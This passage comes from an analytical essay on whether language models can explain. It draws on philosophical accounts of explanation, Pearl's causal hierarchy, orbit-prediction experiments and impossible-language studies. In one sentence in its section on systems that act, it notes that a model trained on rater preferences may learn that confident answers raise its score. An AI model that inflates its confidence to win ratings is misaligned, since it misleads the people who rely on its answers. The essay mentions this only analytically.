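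Some critics object that this standard always favors more detail. A simulation of every molecule in a gas answers more what-if questions than the ideal gas law, but it may give a physicist less insight. Woodward has replied to this objection, but it matters for neural networks because a vast network that answered every what-if question correctly would do very well by this standard, even if no person could follow how it reached its answers.

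### Unification

Michael Friedman in 1974, and later Philip Kitcher, argued that a theory explains by tying different facts together. Newton brought falling bodies and orbiting planets under one theory, and Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. In Kitcher's version, scientists explain more when they derive more facts from fewer patterns of argument. The patterns must also be strict, since a loose enough pattern would fit anything.

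Kitcher used this idea to deal with the flagpole problem. People already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and stars by how each came into being and what has happened to it since. A second pattern that derived size from shadows would add nothing, because the first covers the same cases. If it replaced the first, scientists could derive much less, since many objects cast no shadow. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that this solution doesn't always work. Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' present positions from their future ones as easily as the other way around. The two sets of calculations are equally unified, yet people usually think only the present explains the future.

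Kitcher's unification standard clarifies the essay's complaint about programs that correctly predict how bodies move without using Newton's laws. By that standard, a network that stored one rule for apples, another for cannonballs and thousands more for other objects would explain very little, even if it got every case right. If it handled them all with one short calculation, it would have something like Newton's explanation, whether or not anyone had programmed the law into it. Both networks would make correct predictions about familiar objects, so an examiner would need to test them on unfamiliar kinds of object or look at their calculations to tell them apart.

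Kitcher also meant his account to cover explanations that cite no cause, including some in linguistics. To explain why "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that nobody can reason with John, a linguist derives the meaning from general principles of grammar. This looks more like Kitcher's unification than like naming the force that pulled down an apple. Some mathematical proofs, which involve no causes, also seem to explain why a theorem is true. If the essay's causal definition applied everywhere, it would exclude much of what Chomsky himself calls explanation.

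### Explanations as answers

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question depends on context. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped while another is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. They may also want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station.

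If a child asks why the apple fell when it had been safe in someone's hand, the useful answer is that the person let go. If the child asks why it fell down instead of floating up, the answer is gravity. A machine that always answered "gravity" would meet the essay's standard but often fail to answer the question. An examiner applying van Fraassen's account would ask why the same event happened instead of one alternative, then another, and check whether the answers changed in the right way.

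Van Fraassen held that context can even reverse the direction of an explanation. In his version of the flagpole example, someone chooses a tower's height so that its shadow will have a certain length, and the shadow then seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's desire for the shadow, rather than the shadow itself, explains the height. They also objected that van Fraassen set no limit on what counts as a relevant answer, so that the positions of the planets could "explain" when a person died. He can answer that current science excludes astrology, but then the distinction between explanations and non-explanations depends mostly on science.

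The essay's harshest charge, that successful prediction without explanation is "pseudoscience," depends on a disputed view of what science is for. Van Fraassen thinks that pure science aims to describe everything observable correctly, and that explaining is one way people use the results. If he is right, a machine that predicted every observation would have achieved that aim.

### Hard-to-vary explanations

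The physicist David Deutsch asks how easily someone could change an explanation's details and still account for the same facts. His TED talk *A new way to explain explanation* (Deutsch, 2009) compares two accounts of the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps the goddess Persephone and frees her on condition that she return regularly. Whenever she returns, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the earth cold. The modern account is that the earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans toward the sun for half the year and away for the other half.

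The myth is testable. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter should come everywhere at once, but Australia has summer during the Greek winter. The Greeks could easily have repaired the story by saying that Demeter drives the heat from her own region into the other hemisphere. They could also have replaced the marriage contract with revenge, as in Deutsch's alternative, where Persephone escapes and then returns each spring to cool Hades's realm, which pushes warm air up to the surface. Only the story connects the myth's details to the seasons. In the tilt theory, every detail has a function, and if the seasons had come at the same time in both hemispheres, no small change could have saved it.

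*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper about how to judge accounts of what happens inside neural networks, turns this criterion into a formula. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if the score is at a local peak, so that small edits to its symbols lower the score. Replacing "contract" with "revenge" in the myth changes neither accuracy nor complexity much, so the myth is not at a peak. The formula leaves open how to measure complexity, and different choices may favor different explanations. Counting edits to symbols also means that the wording of an explanation could affect its score.

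Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for the facts, if it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or if someone could easily adapt it to account for anything. A bad explanation need not be false, and a good one may later turn out to be less true than a bad one. This fits the essay's view that an explanation can be wrong.

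The third fault closely resembles Chomsky's main complaint about language models as theories of human language. He argues that a theory explains nothing about human languages if it would fit impossible ones equally well.

Deutsch's criterion suggests a different test of whether a model can itself explain. An examiner could falsely tell the model that astronomers have found winter arriving in both hemispheres at once, then ask it to defend the tilt theory. A good explainer would answer that the tilt cannot produce this result, so either the report or the theory must be wrong. A poor one would make up a detail to reconcile them. Before ChatGPT, *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) described producing hard-to-vary explanations as a key unsolved challenge for AI researchers.

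### Popper on improbable theories

Premise 4 of the essay's argument rests on a quotation from Popper that scientists seek "powerful and highly improbable theories." The wording in the 1962 text is "powerful and improbable theories," but the idea is Popper's.

His reasoning starts from content, meaning how much a statement rules out. The more it says, the more ways it has of being false, so the lower its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he measured a theory's content by its logical improbability. For a hypothesis h, this gives

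Ct(h) = 1 − P(h)

Popper illustrated the point with a weather forecast. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" says more than "It will rain on Friday." It is also less likely to be true, because two things have to go right:

P(a and b) ≤ P(a), so Ct(a and b) ≥ Ct(a)

If the chance of rain on Friday is 0.3, the chance of a fine Saturday is 0.6 and the two are independent, the joint forecast has a probability of 0.18 and a content of 0.82. The forecast for Friday alone has a content of 0.7. Einstein's theory is improbable in this sense because it makes precise claims about a vast range of events, not because curved space-time is strange.

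Popper did not admire improbability for its own sake. "The moon is hollow and full of gold" is very improbable, but it explains nothing about apples. He gave a separate formula for how well a theory t explains evidence e:

E(t, e) = [P(e | t) − P(e)] / [P(e | t) + P(e)]

Here P(e | t) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. If an observation has a probability of 0.01 without the theory and 1 with it, the theory scores about 0.98. The theory about the moon leaves the probability of an apple's fall unchanged, so it scores zero. Popper also wanted theories to be well corroborated, that is, to have survived severe tests.

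Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, disagree with Popper. They hold that scientists look for theories that the evidence makes probable. They can agree with him that a bold theory starts with a low probability, and add that successful tests raise it.

But even if Popper was right, his point does not apply to a language model's probabilities, which are about the next words in a text. Multiplying them together gives the probability of a whole sentence:

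P(sentence | context) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | context, word 1) × ...

The probability a language model assigns to a phrase measures how likely those words are to appear at that point in a text. A good model will assign a high probability to "mass bends space-time" after "Einstein showed that apples fall because," and to "the earth is their natural place" after "Aristotle taught that apples fall because." Both probabilities can be high even though the theories conflict, because each depends on whose view the writer is reporting, not on whether the theory is true.

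The two kinds of probability can even change in opposite directions. Adding "or it won't" to "It will rain on Friday" makes the sentence certain to be true and leaves it with no content, but the longer text can never be more probable than its opening words. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, had already separated the content of a sentence from the statistical rarity of a message, which communication engineers measured.

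A weaker version of the premise holds. A model that learns to continue existing texts will tend to continue them in the usual way. One trained only on writing from before Newton would probably complete "apples fall because" with Aristotle's answer. A new explanation is by definition missing from the texts, and it often contradicts them. This tendency toward the usual therefore hinders finding new explanations much more than repeating known ones.

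A program that favors likely words can still write a sentence that nobody has written before. If it gives each word it chooses in a 20-word sentence a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. A user can also ask for unusual ideas, and further training can reward answers for being correct instead of typical.

Popper held that people get from observations to a good theory by jumping to any theory and then testing it, eliminating many bad ones. He thought that even an amoeba proceeds by trial and error, and that Einstein differed in deliberately looking for his own mistakes. If Popper was right, a machine's first guesses may be mostly dull or wrong, provided that something tests them severely and discards the failures. Chomsky's essay could therefore have used Popper to argue that a chatbot of 2023 tested its own guesses too little, which would have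 been a better argument than the one about probability.

### Stating, finding and understanding

The claim that a machine cannot explain can mean that it cannot state an explanation, that it cannot create one, or that it does not think when it gives one. The essay's wording suggests all three. It refers to the capacity "to say" what could not be the case, describes a mind that seeks "to create explanations," and says of the sentence on gravity, "That is thinking."

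Stating an explanation means producing the right words. Popper argued that knowledge in an objective sense can exist in a book or library without anyone having it in mind. A person who knows the subject can tell whether a program can state an explanation just by reading what it writes.

Finding an explanation means producing one that was not available before. The evidence has to show that the explanation was missing from the training text and the question, and that it survived later tests. It also matters how much of the work people did, since a researcher may have chosen the problem, supplied the main idea or picked one good answer out of hundreds. Even a strong record of discovery wouldn't show what the finder understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of Popper that theories usually have consequences their authors never considered, as Einstein's special theory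 of relativity did.

Understanding an explanation is harder to define. Most physics teachers understand relativity but did not discover it, and a student may recite it correctly without understanding it. One sign of understanding is the ability to use an explanation in new circumstances, such as saying what would happen if the wire were a loop or the earth were lighter. Some people also require the right kind of internal process, or conscious experience. Answers to new questions help test whether a system can use an explanation, but testing claims about its internal process requires examining the network. Good answers alone cannot show that the system has conscious experience.

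Most of the tests that follow from the philosophers' accounts check whether a program can use an explanation. They also check whether it can find one, but only if the explanation is new. A program could pass some tests and fail others.

| Account | Standard example | Test for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | Newton's laws and the position of Mars | Can it derive the event from true laws and starting conditions? |
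| Interventions | The field around a charged wire | Can it say what would change, and what would not, if someone altered each factor? |
| Unification | One theory for falling bodies and planets | Does it cover many unlike cases with a few strict patterns? |
| Answers to why-questions | The warped conductor | Does its answer change correctly when the alternatives in question change? |
| Hard to vary | The tilt of the earth's axis | Does it admit that its explanation fails when the facts contradict it, instead of patching it? |
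| The 2023 essay | The falling apple | Can it give a cause and say what would have happened without it? |

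## Does the design of a language model rule out explaining?

Chomsky and his co-authors called the defects of chatbots "ineradicable" but offered no proof. The nearest thing to a proof comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. Pearl and his colleagues have shown that, in general, you cannot work out what would happen if someone intervened from records of what happened. Even a complete set of experiments is usually not enough to work out counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if something had been different. If a language model learns only from records, and explaining requires counterfactuals, then a larger model or more text should not enable it to explain.

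### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's three levels correspond to three kinds of question. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with aspirin, where X = 1 means that a person took an aspirin and Y = 1 means that the headache went away.

- **Seeing:** How often do headaches go away among people who took aspirin? This is P(Y = 1 | X = 1).
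- **Doing:** If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? This is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside.
- **Imagining:** I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone away anyway? This is P(Yₓ₌₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1), where Yₓ₌₀ is the value Y would have had with X set to 0.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, label the level of imagining "explanatory." The New York Times essay's sentence about the apple and gravity belongs at this level because it describes what would have happened without the cause.

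Observational data can suggest the opposite of what would happen if we intervened. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly for a symptom that only resistant people have, so the people who take it were already more likely to survive. A program that had learned the survival rates perfectly could predict who would live and still recommend giving the drug to everyone, which would kill more people than giving it to nobody.

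### Two examples with coins

Suppose that two displays, X and Y, always match. Half the time both show 1, and half the time both show 0. At least two mechanisms would produce this record:

- **Direct cause:** X shows the result of a fair coin toss, and Y copies X.
- **Hidden coin:** Nobody can see the coin, U, and it sets both displays, so X = U and Y = U.

Now someone forces X to show 1. If Y copies X, Y also shows 1, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1. If the hidden coin sets Y, forcing X makes no difference to Y, and the probability is 0.5. A million ordinary trials would not distinguish the two mechanisms, but ten forced trials almost certainly would, because with a hidden coin the chance that Y shows 1 all ten times is less than one in a thousand.

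Experiments also have limits. Let X now mean that a patient received a treatment and Y that the patient recovered. A researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets the treatment. Each patient also has a hidden trait U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one possible world, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect on anyone. In another, Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. In this second world, the treatment cures everyone with U = 0 and prevents everyone with U = 1 from recovering.

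| U | X | Recovery if Y = U | Recovery if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both worlds, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover. The cures and harms cancel out exactly, so no trial, however large, would reveal a difference.

Suppose a patient received the treatment and recovered. To find out whether she would have recovered without it, one infers U from what happened, changes X to 0 and calculates Y again. If Y = U, her recovery means that U = 1, so she would have recovered anyway. If Y = X xor U, her recovery means that U = 0. Without the treatment Y would have been 0, so she would not have recovered. Explaining her recovery therefore requires knowing which equation is true, and the trial results can't show that.

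### What the theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues describe any system of causes with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each observable variable and a probability distribution for the hidden factors. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that the three levels stay distinct for almost every such model, so the coin examples are not unusual. "Almost every" means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance that a lower level would settle everything at a higher level would be zero.

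In the first part of the proof, Bareinboim and colleagues separate seeing from doing by showing that every model has a rival that produces the same records but reacts differently to some intervention. They can often build this rival by letting one hidden factor, like the hidden coin, drive all the variables. In the second part, they separate doing from imagining by swapping outcomes between a few hidden circumstances, which changes some counterfactuals but keeps every experimental total the same.

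There are exceptions. If experiments show that Y always copies X, as in the direct-cause example, they also show what Y would have been had X been different. More importantly, the theorem concerns data without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result, and much of their work is about combining observations with partial knowledge of what affects what to draw causal conclusions. In the invented example, a doctor who knows why colleagues prescribe the drug can correct for those reasons.

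The theorem applies equally to people, which matters for the argument against language models. Astronomers cannot remove the sun to see what the planets would do, but they say with confidence that the planets would fly off because they assume, for example, that the same simple laws hold everywhere. A machine that needed something besides data would be in the same position.

The theorem leaves open whether a learner's assumptions are inborn, built into a network's design or taken from what other people have written. It therefore does not support the reply, which defenders of Chomsky could make, that only people are born with suitable assumptions.

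### Text that contains causal claims

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that, in his view, systems cannot do if they learn only associations. A text predictor resembles such a system, except that its training text often includes reports of what happened when someone intervened. If the record of the two displays includes the sentence "When the engineer forced X to 1, Y still showed 0 about half the time," a reader can rule out the direct-cause mechanism without touching the equipment.

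Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A researcher could try to establish the causal direction by measuring altitude and temperature in many places and adding assumptions about the form of the relationship. A language model can learn it from Wikipedia, where someone has already written it down. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gets a causal question right, it has learned a correlation between causal facts in text. They call such models "causal parrots" and argue that learning from physical measurements can count as understanding, but reading the article does not.

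Zečević and colleagues plausibly explain how the models get answers, but they contrast this too sharply with understanding. Most people also learned from others that air gets colder with altitude, and few have measured it. In the same paper, they say that whether a model is "causal" with respect to a question doesn't depend on where the fact came from. A better reason to call something a parrot would be that it can repeat the sentence about altitude but can't say whether heating the air on a mountain would lower the mountain. Whether a language model can answer that question needs to be tested, since the theorem does not predict the result.

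Text can also teach a learner how to find causes. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate an expert who first experimented on a set of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents did not choose any experiments during training, but once they could act at test time, they experimented for themselves and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. In a more complex environment, they needed explanations in words to do this. A language model trained only on text could also apply such strategies after seeing a few examples with explanations.

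This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agents learned a procedure by watching and got the missing information later by intervening. Lampinen and colleagues add that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and that it was still unclear whether agents could learn this way in less simplified environments. But their result undermines the inference that a system trained only on observations is confined to them forever. That inference fails for any system that can act after training.

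### Systems that act

Most language models in use have also had further training with rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary pattern learning at the level of seeing and reinforcement learning at the level of doing, because a system that tries an action and receives a reward learns what its action causes.

What a language model learns from rewards depends on what it can change. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass tests can change a line, run the program and find out whether that line caused the failure. If a model is instead rewarded for answers that people prefer, it can affect only the people who rate it. It may learn that confident answers raise its score, but it can't test what a drug does by telling raters about it.

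Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approached the question from the other side. They asked what must be true of an agent that already copes well with change, and proved that it must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent makes nearly the best possible decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment. Each change is an intervention on one or more variables, or a random mixture of such interventions.
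- Its decision does not affect the other variables that determine its score. Someone who bets on a horse race without influencing the horses meets this condition.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works, so no single decision is best whatever happens.

Under these conditions, and for almost all environments, an observer can reconstruct the causal structure from the agent's decisions alone. In the example of the two displays, suppose that someone forces X to 1 and offers the agent a choice between $75 and a bet that pays $100 if Y shows 1. An agent that treats Y as a copy of X should take the bet, which is certain to pay. One that attributes both displays to a hidden coin should take the $75, because the bet is worth only $50 on average. In their proof, Richens and Everitt vary the mixture of interventions and work out the probabilities from the points at which the agent's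 decision switches. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets an approximate model.

Critics often argue that a system without a causal model will fail when circumstances change. If so, a system that does not fail must have one, however its makers trained it. But the theorem does not show that any language model is this robust, and good performance on familiar tasks is not enough to meet its conditions. The model it guarantees represents the effects of interventions, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that such a model does not in general determine the counterfactuals. It could represent that the treatment leaves the recovery rate at one half without representing whether the treatment cured a particular patient.

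A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers goals instead of changes in the environment. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Like the earlier result, this one applies to capable agents and doesn't extend to everything that predicts well.

### Does good prediction require a grasp of causes?

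Many people expect that a network that predicts well enough will discover causes, because they think using causes is the most efficient way to predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits. Newton's law yields the same orbits and also applies to many other problems.

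Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets and the sun as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. The network had no other physics to learn from. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions account for all the variation). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

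They then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to output the force on each planet. They reasoned that a network that already relied on Newton's law would need only a few examples to get the rest right. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's other answers were poor. They also trained it to give the size of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. Newton's law is

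F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had acquired a collection of rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits and did not carry over.

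The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The law of gravitation was certainly in the training text, so the difficulty was in recognizing that it applied or in using it. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

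Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the further training had destroyed what Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After further training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. The network had lost some of its information about speed and distance, apparently because the small training set was so uniform (the star had the same mass in every example) that the network didn't need it. A formula search on the probe's estimates found a 1/r² term, along with some leftover terms.

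This shows that Vafa and colleagues' test can miss information that a network contains, but not that the network predicted orbits by computing gravity. Force is proportional to acceleration, and three successive positions are enough to calculate acceleration, so a network that predicts the next position accurately will tend to contain something close to the force, whatever method it uses. As with probes for grammar, only changing its internal record of the force could show whether the network uses it.

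Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, as if they were words. Their network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and learned it only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

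On simplified orbits, a network given the previous 100 positions contained nearly exact values for the shape of the ellipse (R² about 0.998) but less exact ones for the force (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the two most recent positions, the values for the force became nearly exact (about 0.999) and those for the ellipse became less exact. They describe the network given 100 positions as Keplerian and the one given two as Newtonian. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which in Newton's physics is enough to determine how it will move next.

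The result shows that a network trained only to predict can arrive at something like Newton's law, and the changes that produced it were very general. But the Keplerian network predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Rewarding accuracy alone would therefore have selected the Keplerian network. That supports Chomsky's view that predictive success is the wrong measure, but not his conclusion that machine learning can achieve nothing but predictive success.

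*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) points to the same conclusion. The researchers kept the task of predicting the next position but also trained their network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's longer forecasts improved, even though it didn't use the angular momentum output to make them. The extra training had changed how the network represented the orbit.

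Sometimes the data make the law impossible to find. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example similar to the two displays, in which an object moves in a circle around a fixed center. Under one law, the pull weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity. Under another, it grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. With suitable units, both laws produce exactly the same circle at the same speed, so even an endless, perfect recording would not show which law is true. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would distinguish the laws, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one.

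Many of the orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data were elongated, and elongated orbits do distinguish the two laws. Gravity puts the sun at a focus of the ellipse, off to one side, while a spring-like pull would put it at the center. The data therefore contained evidence for Newton's law, and the network's design and training determined how much the network used it.

### Which systems does the argument cover?

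The argument from Pearl's levels is strongest against a system that learns only from records of observations, makes no useful assumptions and cannot act. No chatbot fits that description. Even the March 2023 version of ChatGPT had been trained on many reports of experiments, and then trained further on people's ratings. Later systems differ in what they can learn from, and so in which questions they can answer.

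| System | What it can learn from | What this does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction alone | Observations, experiments and causal claims that people have written down | Causes that nobody has investigated |
| Further training on people's preferences | Also the effects of its answers on raters | The effects of anything outside the conversation |
| Further training on correct results | Also the effects of its choices on programs, proofs or games | Causes in the world beyond those tasks |
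| Long reasoning before answering | No new data, but more of the consequences of what it has | Anything the data and assumptions leave open |
| Tools and experiments | Also the results of interventions it chooses | Counterfactuals that no experiment can settle |

Long reasoning can help a system use causal knowledge and work out which experiment would supply more, but it can't replace the experiment. In the example of the treated patient, thinking for a year would not reveal whether Y = U or Y = X xor U. Once someone supplies the equation, the counterfactual takes three short steps, and a system is less likely to skip one if it writes them out.

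With tools, a system can carry out the experiment as well. It can change a program and run it again, adjust a simulation or, with laboratory equipment, change something physical. It then has the same kinds of evidence as a scientist, and the theorem is no longer a reason to treat the two differently. The theorem does not address whether the system is able to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions.

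The argument still holds in a narrower case. Suppose a hospital has records of who took a new drug and who recovered, but nobody has run a trial or knows how doctors chose which patients got it. Neither a language model of any size nor a doctor could tell from those records whether the drug works.

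## Can language models tell possible human languages from impossible ones?

Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility." Researchers can test this claim by comparing how well the same kind of network learns English and a distorted version of English. Small transformers often learn the real language somewhat better, but the margin depends heavily on the distortion and the training setup. A November 2026 test of much larger models found similar performance on the real and distorted languages.

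### What makes a language impossible

An impossible language is an invented one whose rules, linguists believe, no child could acquire in the normal way. The rules can still be easy to state and to apply on paper. English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. Speakers of an impossible language might move the third word instead. "The dog will bark" would still become "Will the dog bark?", but "The dog in the corner will bark" would become "In the dog the corner will bark?"

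English speakers form a yes-or-no question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, wherever it occurs. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark," it is the eighth word. To find it, they have to treat "the dog that will chase the cat" as one unit, which linguists call a constituent. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, uses these examples and says that rules based on constituents are everywhere in human languages, while patterns that only counting can describe are unheard of.

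People can still learn such rules as a kind of puzzle. Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same words. One invented rule put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence. The volunteers mastered both kinds, although they reacted faster with the real rules. Brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased over time only when they learned real rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that the volunteers learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one.

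Other evidence suggests that people are less flexible learners. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, describe a 1993 study of an invented language called Epun. Neither a man with an extraordinary gift for languages nor a group of ordinary adults mastered its rule for emphasis, which depended on finding the third word. Nobody can settle the question by experimenting on children, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. Linguists also have no agreed theory of what separates possible languages from impossible ones, as Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) stress in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. Researchers therefore choose examples that they expect everyone to accept as impossible.

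### The experiment behind the essay's claim

The essay's sentence about "equal facility" linked to a single experiment, the one by Mitchell and Bowers. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design older than the transformer, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They also trained it on three distorted versions, in which each sentence began normally and changed after a marker at a random point:

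- **Reversed:** The rest of the sentence ran backward. "The man whose dog barks likes apples" could become "The man whose dog," then the marker, then "apples likes barks."
- **Repeated:** One randomly chosen word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- **Recoded:** A fixed code replaced every remaining word with a different one.

Mitchell and Bowers then gave each network the beginning of a sentence, with the distortion placed just before the verb, and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the correct verb form, singular or plural. Accuracy was 79.3% for both ordinary English and the reversed version, 73.2% with the repeated word, and 75.6% with the recoded vocabulary. None of the differences was statistically significant.

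For this one rule and this kind of network, the essay's claim holds up. But the test doesn't show how fast the networks learned or how well they predicted the rest of each sentence. ChatGPT is also a different kind of network, a transformer, and a small study suggests that this difference matters. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained LSTMs and GPT-2 small, a transformer, on English and two altered versions of it. One version was fully reversed, and in the other the position of "not" depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2's final penalty for wrong predictions was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed English as on real English, while the LSTMs' results hardly differed. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

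### Shuffling, reversing and counting

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test on transformers. They started from BabyLM, a collection of English text for research on models that learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. For each rule they tested, they rewrote every sentence according to that rule and trained GPT-2 small from scratch on the result five times, each time from a different random starting point. During training, they regularly tested each model on 10,000 new sentences rewritten in the same way.

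The rules fell into three families. Some shuffled the tokens of a sentence, either at random, or in a fixed order for each sentence length, or only within small windows. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The counting rules removed the verb's ending and put a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural, four words or four tokens after the verb. Here is one sentence in English and in two of the altered languages:

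- **English:** He cleans his very messy bookshelf.
- **Every other token first:** He his messy he . cleans very books lf
- **Counting words:** He clean his very messy bookshelf S.

(GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books," "he" and "lf," and the shuffles move these pieces separately.)

Kallini and colleagues first compared perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It comes from the same penalty that drives training:

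perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | earlier tokens))

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. After about 500 training steps, the networks' perplexities clearly differed. Perplexity was highest for random shuffling, followed by the fixed shuffles for each length and then the shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their comparison text, English with an added marker, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs.

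An average over all tokens can hide trouble with a single rule, so the researchers also measured surprisal, the training penalty for a single token in bits, at the S and P markers. The markers had the lowest surprisal in an English-like comparison language that puts them right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf." When the researchers left the marker out, the word in its place also stood out most in that language. The networks did learn to predict the markers in the counting languages, but less well, and they did better at counting tokens than words.

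Finally, Kallini and colleagues ran each network on two matching sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and copied some of the internal values from the plural run into the singular one. If the network then favored P over S, those values carried the information that the subject was plural. In all three languages, this information was at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The network for the English-like language reached almost 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, sooner than the other two.

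GPT-2 small therefore did not learn all of these languages equally easily, though the essay's claim requires that it do so. But it did learn a rule that depends on counting words, which is the kind of rule linguists most often cite as one humans can't acquire.

### Were the altered languages fair tests?

Futrell and Mahowald cited these results as evidence that language models have biases in line with human languages. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that the languages GPT-2 had trouble learning would be hard for any learner, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a shuffle that differs for each sentence length amounts to many arbitrary languages in one. But GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which Bowers and Mitchell consider enough to reject it as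 a model of how humans learn.

A short calculation supports the objection that high perplexity on randomly shuffled sentences doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the language. Suppose a sentence has five different words and only one sensible order. Random shuffling makes all 120 orders equally likely, so even a perfect learner's perplexity per word would be about 2.6 times as high (the fifth root of 120) as without shuffling.

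The fixed shuffles are different, because anyone who knows the rule can undo them. Each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence and is equally probable:

P(altered sentence) = P(original sentence)

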